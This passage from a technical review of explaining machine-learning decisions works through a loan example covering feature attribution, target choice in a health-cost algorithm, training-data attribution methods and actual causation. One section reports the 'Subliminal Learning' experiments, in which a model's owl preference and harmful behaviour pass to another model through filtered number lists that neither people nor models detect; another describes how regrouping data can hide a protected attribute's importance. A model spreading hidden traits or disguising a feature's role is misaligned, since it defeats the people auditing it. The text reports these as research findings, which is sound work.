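The other experiments are more worrying because they kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to the explanation software. For one person, the team replaced the exact age with the median age of one of 12 equal ranges. Age dropped from first to fifth in the ranking, although the model's decision about that person did not change. The team then used a search program to try 300 sets of age boundaries and find the one that ranked age lowest.

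They limited this search using a measure they call fidelity, the share of explanations whose scores still add up to the model's original decision.

| Change to the data | Fidelity, income task | Fidelity, insurance task |
|---|---|---|
| Two age ranges | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| Seven age ranges | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| White merged with Black, Asian merged with Other | 98.1% | 98.0% |

Merging the White and Black categories in the insurance task reduced the importance of race almost to zero. A company could therefore make a protected characteristic look irrelevant with a step that many analysts would consider harmless. However, in the paper's formal description of the attack, the model trains on the altered data, while elsewhere the paper describes the model as fixed, so it's hard to be sure exactly how the team produced each result.

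Fidelity is also a weak test, because an explanation passes as long as its total is on the same side of the cutoff as the real score. Suppose our lender replaced the applicant's ratio of 40 with 36, the typical value for its range, and explained the resulting score of 23. That score would still mean a refusal, so the explanation would pass, even though it would give the ratio 3 points instead of 5. An auditor could catch the error by comparing the 23 with the 25 on file.

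That check works when the lender alters the data only for the explanation. If the lender also trained its model on grouped ratios, the two scores would match, and the auditor would need to know how the lender chose the groups. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover such choices but offer no technical defence.

### Features that people can read

Some grouping is worth keeping, because the form that suits a model is often hard for people to read. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on projects in five fields to describe what makes a feature useful to the people who have to act on it. The table applies the main properties from that paper to loans.

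| Property | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | It contains no unfamiliar codes | "Payment ratio", not "x12" |
| Human-worded | It uses the wording people find natural | "Employment: salaried", not "salaried = TRUE" |
| Understandable | It refers to a real quantity people can reason about | The ratio, not its logarithm |
| Meaningful | People have reason to think it is related to the outcome | Debt payments, not the length of the applicant's name |
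| Trackable | People can link it to the raw data, and can tell if a value is an estimate | Income of 3.0, marked as the training median |
| Simulatable | People can recalculate it themselves | 100 × payments / income |

One of the projects gave social workers a risk score and an explanation to help them decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The model was a linear formula with more than 400 features that people had written by hand. Most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from these features. They struggled with wording such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One couldn't see why a missing date of birth for both parents would lower the risk, although that feature was easy to read.

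In other projects, people wanted the raw data. Security analysts needed to see the web addresses that a suspicious computer had tried to contact, rather than a count of failed requests. Surgeons found averages of a patient's vital signs less useful than the original recordings. Charts that mixed measurements with imputed values confused satellite operators, who asked for the imputed values to be marked.

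These findings come from the team's own projects, so they don't show how much each property improves people's decisions. The team had little other evidence to use. Of the 106 papers it reviewed that mentioned interpretable features, only 30 defined the term even briefly, and only one measured interpretability by testing it on people.

The last two properties are the important ones for our applicant. "Payment ratio: 40" is readable and fairly easy to understand, but nobody could spot the mistake from it. Anyone who knows the true income would easily see the mistake in "Payments of 1.2 divided by an estimated income of 3.0".

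Zytek and colleagues recommend grouping numbers into categories that mean something to the user, such as "infant" and "toddler" for ages. This is compatible with the results on grouping ages, despite the apparent conflict, if the analyst calculates the attribution from the exact values the model used before changing the wording. Age can then appear as "toddler" with its original score. If the grouping happens before the calculation, the score is for a different input.

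### A constructed target

Engineers also construct the outcome that a model learns to predict. When they want to predict something vague, such as need or risk, they have to choose a recorded number to represent it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this choice can matter.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the extra care programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

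The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, 4.8 compared with 3.8. Yet the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, for example, the average cost was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

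Cost doesn't measure need equally well for everyone. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, and Black patients' experiences with doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

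Feature attribution could not have revealed the cause. It would have divided each patient's predicted cost among their diagnoses, medicines and past bills, and every number could have been correct. It would have assigned nothing to race, because the algorithm didn't use it. The decision to predict cost isn't an input, so attribution can't test its effect by switching it on or off. Tracing every feature back to the original insurance claims wouldn't have helped either.

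Testing the choice of target means changing it and training the model again. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, without using race, to predict total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. Among patients in the top 3% of each model's scores, 14.1% were Black for the total cost model and 26.7% for the chronic conditions model.

All three models predicted the outcomes reasonably well. The largest difference was that the cost model's top group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic conditions model. A developer could have justified either target on accuracy alone.

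Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

Reviewers can catch this kind of problem more easily before training. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns that it can go unnoticed if ethical review begins only after a model has been trained and validated. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a test that compares possible targets using a small sample. In the health-cost case, the researchers used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reported that this was enough to identify the target with the least bias. But such a test can only compare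 outcomes that are already recorded.

An explanation should at least name the target accurately. A doctor who reads "Predicted medical costs next year: high" has reason to ask whether cost was the right measure, but one who reads "Need for care: high" does not. Our lender's "risk score" is similarly vague. If the lender's training data counted one late payment as a bad loan, the score would measure the risk of paying late, but an applicant could easily mistake it for the risk of never repaying.

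## Finding the training examples behind a prediction

The 0.5 in the loan formula comes from past applicants' records, so those records are also among the causes of our applicant's score. Training-data attribution estimates how that score would have changed if certain records had been left out of the training data. The direct way to find out is to remove those records and retrain the model.

### Removing one past applicant

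Suppose the lender had only three past applicants and later rated each one's actual risk on the same scale as the score. The table also shows how far each was from the reference applicant, who has a ratio of 30 and a score of 20.

| Past applicant | Ratio | Risk | Deviation in ratio, x | Deviation in risk, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 17 | −10 | −3 |
| B | 40 | 23 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 50 | 32 | 20 | 12 |

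Training looks for the straight line through the reference applicant that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The slope of that line is

$$b = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{30 + 30 + 240}{100 + 100 + 400} = 0.5$$

Our applicant's ratio is 10 above the reference, so the score is 20 + 10 × 0.5 = 25. Without C, the slope is 60/200 = 0.3 and the score is 23. C therefore accounts for 2.0 points of our applicant's score.

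A score of 23 is above the cutoff of 22, so the lender would still have refused the loan. C is a but-for cause of the score of 25 but not of the refusal.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining is too slow for large models, so the usual shortcut is the influence function, a tool from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. Each training example has a weight of 1 if it is in the data and 0 if it isn't. The influence function measures how fast the output changes when we lower an example's weight slightly from 1. To estimate the effect of removing the example, we assume the output keeps changing at that rate until the weight reaches 0.

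If C has weight w, the slope of the loan formula and its rate of change are

$$b(w) = \frac{60 + 240w}{200 + 400w}, \qquad b'(w) = \frac{24{,}000}{(200 + 400w)^2}$$

At w = 1, the rate is 24,000/360,000, or about 0.067. We therefore estimate that removing C lowers the slope by 0.067 and our applicant's score by 0.67 points. The score actually falls by 2.0 points, three times the estimate.

The estimate is too low because C's ratio is so far from the reference that the line has to pass fairly close to C, even if C's weight drops a little. As the weight approaches 0, A and B increasingly determine the fit, and the line moves towards them more quickly. The rate of change at w = 0 is 0.6, nine times the rate at w = 1.

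For least squares, dividing the estimate by 1 − h makes it exact, where h is the example's leverage, its share of the sum of x². For C, h is 400/600 = 2/3, so the corrected estimate is 0.67/(1/3) = 2.0. If the lender had thousands of similar past applicants, each one's leverage would be close to 0, and the uncorrected estimate would be almost exact.

For a model with many parameters, the estimated change in an output f from removing an example z is

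$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇L(z) is the rate at which the error on z changes with each parameter, and ∇f is the corresponding rate for the output. The Hessian matrix H measures how sharply the total training error curves around the fitted parameters. With the error defined as ½(y − bx)², the loan case gives 10 × (1/600) × (−40) = −0.67, as before.

Neural networks cause two problems for this formula. First, the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters would need a matrix with a billion billion entries. Methods such as EK-FAC replace it with a simpler matrix. Second, the formula assumes that training has found the one best fit, but a neural network can have many different solutions, and training often stops before reaching any of them. *MAGIC* notes that influence functions predict the effects of removing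 data very well for simple models such as linear regression, but that the approximations used for neural networks often correlate only weakly with the actual effects.

### Other ways to divide the credit

Neural networks learn in small steps, each of which adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a few examples. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up how much each example changed the result during these steps. In practice, it uses a few copies of the model saved during training instead of every step. The original method tracks the error on a test case, but the same sum works for a score.

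TracIn takes little compute because it needs no Hessian. But it measures how much each example's own updates changed the prediction, and removing an example would also have changed every later step. Suppose training starts with a slope of 0 and reaches 0.5 in one step. C then gets 4 of the 5 points above the reference score, and A and B get half a point each. If training continues, the slope stays at 0.5 because C's updates raise it as much as those of A and B lower it. After ten steps, the model is the same as it was after one, but C has 10 points and A and B have −2.5 each.

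Data Shapley, introduced by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou in 2019, applies the Shapley formula to training examples. An exact calculation would require training a model on every possible subset of the examples, so the method estimates the result by sampling orders in which the examples could be added. This still means training many models. For neural networks, random differences between training runs can also hide the small effect of a single example.

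The datamodels method, from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its training subset. The method can be accurate because the formula is fitted to the results of real retraining, but it may need thousands of models or more. TRAK, published in 2023, is designed to get similar results from only a few trained models by using compressed records of how each example affects the parameters.

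We can work out all of these for the loan case if we assume a lender with no past applicants would score everyone 20. The table shows how many points each past applicant adds to our applicant's score.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without that applicant | −0.4 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| Influence function | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| TracIn after one step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| TracIn after ten steps | −2.5 | −2.5 | 10 |
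| Data Shapley | 0.77 | 0.77 | 3.47 |
| Linear formula fitted to all eight subsets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

All the methods rank C highest, but they differ on whether A and B raised or lowered the score. On its own, either A or B makes the model predict that risk rises with the payment ratio, which raises our applicant's score. Once C is in the data, A and B mostly make the line less steep, which lowers the score. Data Shapley averages over both situations, while retraining without one applicant measures only the second. Data Shapley therefore gives A's effect the wrong sign if the question is what this model would have predicted without a particular record.

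Removing one record at a time can understate the influence of examples that repeat each other. Suppose C's record was in the training data twice. The slope would be 0.54 and our applicant's score 25.4. Removing one copy would lower the score by only 0.4 points, but removing both would lower it by 2.4. The analyst has to remove related examples together to see their full effect.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

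*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* describes the standard test of these methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers choose many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. They predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and real outputs. A score of 1 means the method ranked the models in exactly the right order, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

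Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. In the loan case, the influence function would get a perfect score of 1 for predicting what happens when we remove A, B or C, even though its estimate for C is only a third of the true effect. *MAGIC* found that the estimates from TRAK and EK-FAC weren't even of the right order of magnitude.

In a test on linear regression with 100 training examples, *Integrated Influence* (2025) found that influence functions scored slightly higher than TracIn when the data contained little noise. Methods differ much more on neural networks, where the best results come from MAGIC, introduced in the paper of the same name. MAGIC fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so only a change in the training data can change the model. It then works backwards through the whole training run, step by step, to calculate exactly how the output responds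 to each example's weight.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the underlying calculation and used it on models with up to 2 billion parameters.

MAGIC removes the error that comes from simplifying the Hessian, but it still assumes a constant rate of change. For C, it would give 0.67 points, not 2.0. That assumption hardly affects tests that remove a random 1% of a large dataset, because no single example is likely to dominate. MAGIC's predictions were less accurate in tests that removed more of the data, up to 20%.

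Two groups tested MAGIC further. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, compared its predictions with 300 retrained models at each of two removal rates. They used an image classifier with 10 million parameters and an existing language model with 92 million, which they trained further (fine-tuned) on short stories. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The table gives the main results.

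| Source | What the models learned from the data | Method | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGIC* | Image classification | Best earlier method | 0.25 |
| *MAGIC* | Image classification | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| *MAGIC* | Following instructions, by fine-tuning | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classification | MAGIC | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | Short stories, by fine-tuning | MAGIC | 0.995 |
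| Lee and colleagues | Text and arithmetic, whole training run | MAGIC, stabilised | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Lee and colleagues | Text and arithmetic, 100 steps at a time | MAGIC | 0.86 to 0.99 |

In the instruction test, the earlier methods did no better than random guessing. The figures from *MAGIC* and Chen and colleagues are for removing 1% of the data.

The method failed on the whole training run for numerical reasons. As the calculation moved backwards, its values grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by more than 10⁵⁰, and almost 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to store. Limiting the growth kept the scores small enough to store, but they predicted the retrained models no better than chance. Lee and colleagues used only 12 subsets for each of two runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a method that works for 100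 steps hasn't been shown to work for the whole of a language model's training. In one of their tests, the LDS had already fallen to −0.08 at 400 steps, although the batch size had changed as well.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studied the sources of error in simpler methods that follow the training steps. The largest source was the training configuration, which the paper addresses with a version of the calculation for AdamW, a widely used training algorithm. The remaining approximation error depended on the number of steps and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

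The other limit is computing time, because MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every prediction it explains. Each pass takes about three to five times as long as training the model. For the image classifier in *MAGIC*, a pass took 15 minutes on one processor. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long for a single prediction, but their total time hardly rises as the number of predictions grows.

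Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs by measuring weighted sums of predictions, since each sum takes only one backward pass. With 50 passes for 500 predictions, their method SPELL had an LDS of 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the stories. These scores were better than those of the other methods they could run with 50 passes, but the correlations are weak. A lender that has to explain one refusal would do better to run the exact calculation.

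### Which results carry over to another training run

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the same examples mattered in different training runs. They divided the training text into blocks and ranked the blocks by their effect on arithmetic problems. When they changed the random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.09 at most. A block may therefore influence an answer in one model but not in another trained on the same data.

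Results were more consistent for types of data. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most influential blocks as in the whole dataset, and this pattern persisted across runs. They were equally common among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their average effect was close to zero.

An average near zero could suggest that these blocks were unimportant. To test this, the team continued training the larger model from a point where it had just begun to solve the test problems, leaving out one type of data at a time.

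| Data left out | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Simple facts | 126 |
| Computer code showing the calculation | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

The model learned nothing useful without the worked examples. The examples had the same format as the test problems, so the result doesn't show whether they taught the model arithmetic or just the expected layout. It does show that adding up small individual effects can badly underestimate the effect of removing a whole type of data.

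For a lender, this means keeping the random seed, the order of the data and the settings from the run that produced its model. Without them, it can only estimate how past applicants' records affect models of this kind on average. A regulator who wants to know whether one branch's records made the model harsher would learn more by retraining it several times without any of them.

### Valuing source rows through a pipeline

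All the methods so far assume that the analyst wants to remove rows from the prepared training data. But preparation can turn one source row into several training rows, or combine rows from different tables. Karlaš and colleagues developed Datascope to calculate Shapley values for the original source rows. It uses the provenance polynomials described earlier to work out which training rows would disappear if a source row were removed.

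Datascope scores each training row by how much it contributes to the model's accuracy or fairness on a set of test cases. These scores help an engineer find bad data, but they don't explain an individual refusal.

Datascope is fast because it replaces the real model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the most common label among the past cases most similar to it. The simplest version uses only the most similar case. A past case then affects the prediction only in subsets of the past cases that leave out every more similar one, and the software can count those subsets without training anything. For an ordinary pipeline that turns each source row into one training row, the computation grows only slightly faster than the number of rows.

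Compared with a method that samples orders and retrains the real model, Datascope was 100 to 1,000 times faster for logistic regression and up to 10,000 times faster for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It could process datasets of up to a million rows in minutes.

To test accuracy, the researchers took 1,000 training examples and gave each label a 50% chance of being wrong. They then corrected the labels in the order that each method suggested and measured how quickly the model improved. Datascope did about as well as the slower method and sometimes better, and both beat correcting labels at random. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no overall accuracy figure. The test shows that Datascope is good at finding wrong labels, which is easier than correctly estimating how much each row contributed.

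The nearest-neighbour classifier can also behave very differently from the real model. B had a payment ratio of 40, the same as our applicant, so a simple nearest-neighbour model would copy B's risk of 23 whether or not C was in the data. It would not show the 2 points that C adds to the real score. Karlaš and colleagues expect the replacement to work well for most large datasets, but recommend the slower method where it doesn't.

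Many pipelines calculate a number from the whole dataset, such as an average or the median income. Recalculating it for every subset would be slow, so Datascope's second simplification is to calculate it once and keep it fixed. In the loan case, the median would stay at 3.0 whichever past applicants we removed, so Datascope would not measure their effect on the fill-in rule.

This is reasonable when the lender removes one row from a large dataset, because the median will barely change. It is riskier when the lender removes a group of rows, such as all the records from one data provider. In some experiments, the team valued 100 data providers instead of individual rows. If one provider had supplied most of the low-income applicants, removing its records could raise the median considerably. The lender can check this by removing the group and rerunning the whole pipeline, including the step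 that calculates the median.

### Similar text and influential text

For language models, a much simpler approach is to search the training data for text that resembles the output. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025 to do this for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds passages in a response that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them. It usually takes a few seconds to search trillions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process).

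A match proves that the passage was in the training data. This can help a reader check a claim against a possible source or notice that the model has copied something. It doesn't show that the document caused the output, and OLMoTrace warns users not to read it that way. The model might have written the same sentence without that document because it had learned the same thing from hundreds of others. An exact search would also miss a document that affected the answer but used different words or even a different language. Lee and colleagues call this kind of matching corroborative and reserve "contributive" for estimates of what would change without the data.

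Influence estimates address the causal question, but that doesn't make them better in practice. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by teaching a language model invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. Since the facts didn't exist anywhere else, the researchers knew which documents the model could have learned them from. They then used each method to search for those documents.

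TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each fact appeared in 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% in the same comparison. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's result to almost zero. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, did well throughout. However, the invented facts used distinctive names, which made searching by words unusually easy, so BM25 might do worse on ordinary text.

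Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how these methods treat individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document hides them. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, makes this worse by giving little weight to any token that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

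$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds error is −log(p/(1 − p)). For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, cross-entropy keeps only 1% of the log-odds signal. A model that has learned a fact well will predict the words that state it confidently, so the method overlooks exactly the words that matter.

The researchers switched to log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, a simple method found 100% of the correct documents, up from 1%, in one test with 50 documents per fact. Across six methods, the average improvement was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

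A method can find documents that state a fact without finding documents whose removal would change the answer. If 50 documents state the same fact, the model could probably still give it after one is removed, just as removing one copy of C barely changes the loan score. In the more convincing test, which used an existing set of real facts, the team removed the documents each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much its accuracy dropped. A bigger drop means the method found documents the model depended on.

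| Method | Drop in accuracy, usual error measure | Drop in accuracy, both changes |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| Simple comparison of gradients | 7% | 23% |

TRAK's drop rose from 8% to 40% with log-odds alone. These results support using influence estimates to choose which documents to test, but the evidence that those documents mattered comes from the retraining. A text search can also suggest documents to test this way.

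### Traits with no visible sign in the data

Searching for similar text and reading the most influential examples both rely on a person recognising the cause when they see it. *Subliminal Learning*, by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025), describes experiments in which a person would not recognise it.

The researchers instructed a language model to love owls and then had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything besides numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, on about 10,000 of the remaining responses. After this training, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

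They repeated the experiment with a model that gave harmful answers because it had been trained, using earlier researchers' methods, to write insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from a normal source.

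Patterns in the numbers must have carried the trait, but people couldn't see them and another language model couldn't reliably detect them. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A pattern that meant "owl" to any reader would still have worked. A mathematical proof from the same study helps explain this. If two models start with the same parameters and the first then changes slightly, training the second to imitate the first's outputs on any subject moves the second's parameters in a similar direction. The proof covers simpler conditions than the experiments, so it doesn't explain every detail.

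Searching these training data for "owl" would find nothing. An accurate influence estimate could in principle detect the effect, but it would probably attribute a tiny share to each of thousands of lists, and reading the top-ranked ones would not help. Comparing two whole datasets that looked alike but came from different models identified the cause.

The data's origin was therefore more informative than anything a person could read in it. A developer who trains on text from another model should record which model produced the text, what instructions and earlier training that model had, and which base model it was built on. If the record contains only "number lists, checked for format", someone investigating the second model's behaviour would have no reason to suspect the lists.

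## Joining the steps into one explanation and testing it

The closest existing system to a complete explanation comes from Missier and colleagues, who also built the PROLIT recorder. It finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then looks up how each of them was prepared. If I(h(x)) is the set of influential training points for the output of model h on case x, and prov(d) is the recorded history of point d, the explanation is

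$$\text{XEE}_h(x) = \{\text{prov}(d_i) \mid d_i \in \mathcal{I}(h(x))\}$$

The team demonstrated XEE ("explainable end-to-end") on the Titanic data. They prepared the data with PROLIT running, trained a small neural network to predict who survived, and asked about passenger 436, Lucile Carter, a 14-year-old travelling first class.

TracIn, one of the training-data methods described earlier, ranked passengers 234, 775 and 262 as the most influential. PROLIT's record then linked passenger 234, Lillian Asplund, who travelled in third class, to the missing age that the script had filled with the median.

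The demonstration ends without explaining why these three passengers were influential. The team speculates that the passengers resembled Carter in age or sex, which isn't very convincing, since passenger 775 was a woman of 54 and passenger 262 a boy of 3. All three survived, as Carter did, and that may matter more.

Nobody checked whether the filled-in age affected the prediction either. Asplund's row also contains her sex, class, fare and survival, and any of these could explain its influence. Even if her row influenced the prediction and the script changed her row, the script's change may not have influenced the prediction. To find out, the team would have to put a different age in her row, retrain the network and see whether the prediction for Carter changed. Asplund was five when the ship sank, so five would be a good age to try. Her real age may also be the source of the unexplained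 5 in the team's diagram.

A bigger gap for our purposes is that the formula leaves out the history of the case being explained. In the loan example, it would return the records of past applicants such as C and the steps that prepared them, but not our applicant's blank income field. Adding that history, prov(x), to the set would fix this.

The approach also requires an explanation method that returns training points, so it cannot use SHAP or other methods that rank features. Missier and colleagues list other methods, larger datasets, text and images, and user studies as future work.

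### Adding provenance to a feature ranking

Oliveira, Duarte and Cordeiro (2024), in *Machine Learning Model Explainability supported by Data Explainability*, start from the features instead. Their tool stores preprocessing steps, training settings and SHAP scores in one database, so a user can look up how the highest-ranked features were made. In one of their Titanic models, the top feature was "Groupsize", which isn't in the original data. A query returned the line of code that created it, which counts the women and boys on board who shared the passenger's last name.

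That line reads the column that records who survived, which is what the model has to predict, but it only counts the entries, so it doesn't reveal the answer. If the programmer had typed "sum" instead of "count", the feature would have been the number of survivors in the group, often including the passenger in question. The model would have looked very accurate in tests and done badly on new passengers. A SHAP chart would show "Groupsize" at the top with either version.

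For our lender, such a tool would show that the payment ratio matters most and that a fill-in rule changed the income column. It wouldn't show whose income was blank, because it records operations by column and ranks features for the model as a whole. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the added history improves the explanation, but they base this on their own reading of the examples.

In *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI*, Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich (2024) use provenance to make explanations faster. Their system, PXAI, records every calculation inside a model as it makes a prediction. When an explanation method changes one input, PXAI repeats only the calculations that depend on it. For a text classifier with more than 50,000 input features, they estimated that changing each feature in turn would take over 30 hours without PXAI. In their experiments, PXAI reduced computing time by up to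 five orders of magnitude.

PXAI's record starts at the model's inputs, so it wouldn't include the blank field either. But the same idea would work for a whole pipeline. For example, if the lender changed only the years in the job, it wouldn't need to repeat the division.

### Rerunning the loan pipeline

The lender can join the steps more directly by changing one thing at a time and running everything that comes after it.

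| Change | Payment ratio | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | Refused |
| Record the true income, 4.0 | 30 | 20 | Accepted |
| Lower the payments to 0.9 | 30 | 20 | Accepted |
| Remove C, the third training row, and retrain | 40 | 23 | Refused |
| Change the years in the job to 6 | 40 | 25 | Refused |

The results are all in the same units and come from the same pipeline, so we can compare the result for a typing error with the result for a training record.

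The run without C keeps the median income at 3.0. A full rerun would recalculate the median, because C's income may have affected it. Without C, the formula is 11 + 0.3R, so a new median of about 3.3 or more would have led to an acceptance.

The last row seems to conflict with causal attribution, which assigned 1.25 or 2.5 of the 5 points to the years for their effect on the ratio. To check whether that credit applies to this file, we have to change the years in the world and follow the effects through the pipeline.

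Suppose each extra year lowers this applicant's true ratio by 1 point, entirely through income. After 6 years in the job instead of 1, the applicant would earn 4.8 thousand instead of 4.0, and the true ratio would be 25. The effect on the score depends on the form:

| Income field | Score after 1 year in the job | Score after 6 years in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in truthfully | 20 | 17.5 |
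| Blank | 25 | 25 |

The fill-in rule cut the path from the job to the ratio. The applicant's years in the job therefore did not contribute to this refusal, unless more years would have made the applicant more likely to fill in the field. Checking each link separately would have missed this, because the job affects income and income normally affects the ratio.

Two but-for causes remain, the blank field and the debt payments. We can't use the reruns to choose between them, because changing either one takes the score to 20. The choice depends on the foil. The blank field is the answer to the applicant's own question, and the debt payments are the answer when the comparison is with the reference applicant.

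Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that change the decision only together. If the applicant had paid 1.05 thousand on debts instead of 1.2, the ratio would be 35 and the score 22.5, still a refusal. Removing C alone gives a score of 23, also a refusal. With both changes, the score is 21.5 and the lender accepts. The table above would have listed both changes as irrelevant to the decision because neither is enough alone.

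### When either cause would have been enough

The opposite problem arises when two causes overlap. Suppose the lender adds a second rule that refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than 2 years. The program makes both checks and refuses the application if it fails either one.

| Change | Score check | Job check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Refused |
| Record the true income | Passes | Fails | Refused |
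| Change the years to 6 | Fails | Passes | Refused |
| Make both changes | Passes | Passes | Accepted |

Under the but-for test, neither the blank field nor the short time in the job now counts as a cause of the refusal. This is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, according to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), but it fails in cases like this.

Theories of actual causation are attempts to repair it. They are used to identify what caused one particular event, and they allow the analyst to control some other facts while changing the suspected cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition in 2001, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened it.

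The original definition lets the analyst give other variables values they didn't have, within limits. If we suppose the applicant had been in the job for 6 years, the blank field decides the outcome, so it counts as a cause. The same reasoning makes the short time in the job a cause. Halpern's modified definition lets the analyst hold other variables only at their actual values. Under this definition, neither fact is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is "part of a cause". All versions agree on ordinary but-for causes, so the choice between them doesn't affect the original loan case.

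Holding facts at their real values is useful when one cause prevents another from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects all women outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her because she is a woman. So neither her sex nor her credit is a but-for cause.

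But Alice never failed a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her sex, the bank accepts her. No fact we could hold fixed makes her credit matter in the same way. Her sex is therefore the actual cause, which is surely the right answer.

Feature attribution can't find it. This bank lends only to men with good credit, so its decisions depend on sex and credit in the same way. If half of the applicants are men and half of each sex have good credit, the average chance of a loan is ¼. Alice is a woman without good credit, so interventional attribution gives −⅛ to each of her two features.

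Our lender could create the same situation by checking the job first and stopping if that check fails. This program would make the same decisions as one that makes both checks, so nobody could tell the two apart by changing the inputs and comparing the decisions. A record of which steps ran would distinguish them. In the program that stops early, the short time in the job caused the refusal and the blank field didn't.

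That would still be poor advice on its own. If the applicant waited a year and applied again with the income field blank, the application would fail the score check. The applicant needs to know about both obstacles, including the one that didn't cause the first refusal.

The verdict can also depend on how the analyst describes the system, as *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out. Suppose the program that makes both checks also stores a reason code: "score only", "job only" or "both". We can hold "score only" and "job only" at their actual value, "no". If the score then passes, "both" also becomes "no", and the program accepts the application. Under Halpern's modified definition, the blank field is now a cause by itself, even though the lender makes the same decisions as before.

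Halpern defends this kind of result by arguing that someone who includes such variables must care how the outcome came about. He also says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. It's safer for a lender to report the results of the reruns, such as "both of these had to change", than to say only whether something was a cause.

Exact searches for actual causes soon become slow because the software has to try many combinations of facts to hold fixed. In a simulated test by Urbaniak and colleagues, an exact search exceeded the one-hour limit at 17 variables. Their method samples combinations instead and gives each suspected cause a graded score. It still identified the right causes 85% of the time at 89 variables. But it needs a full causal model that can simulate what would have happened, and sampling can miss a rare combination that matters.

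### How often a cause is necessary or sufficient

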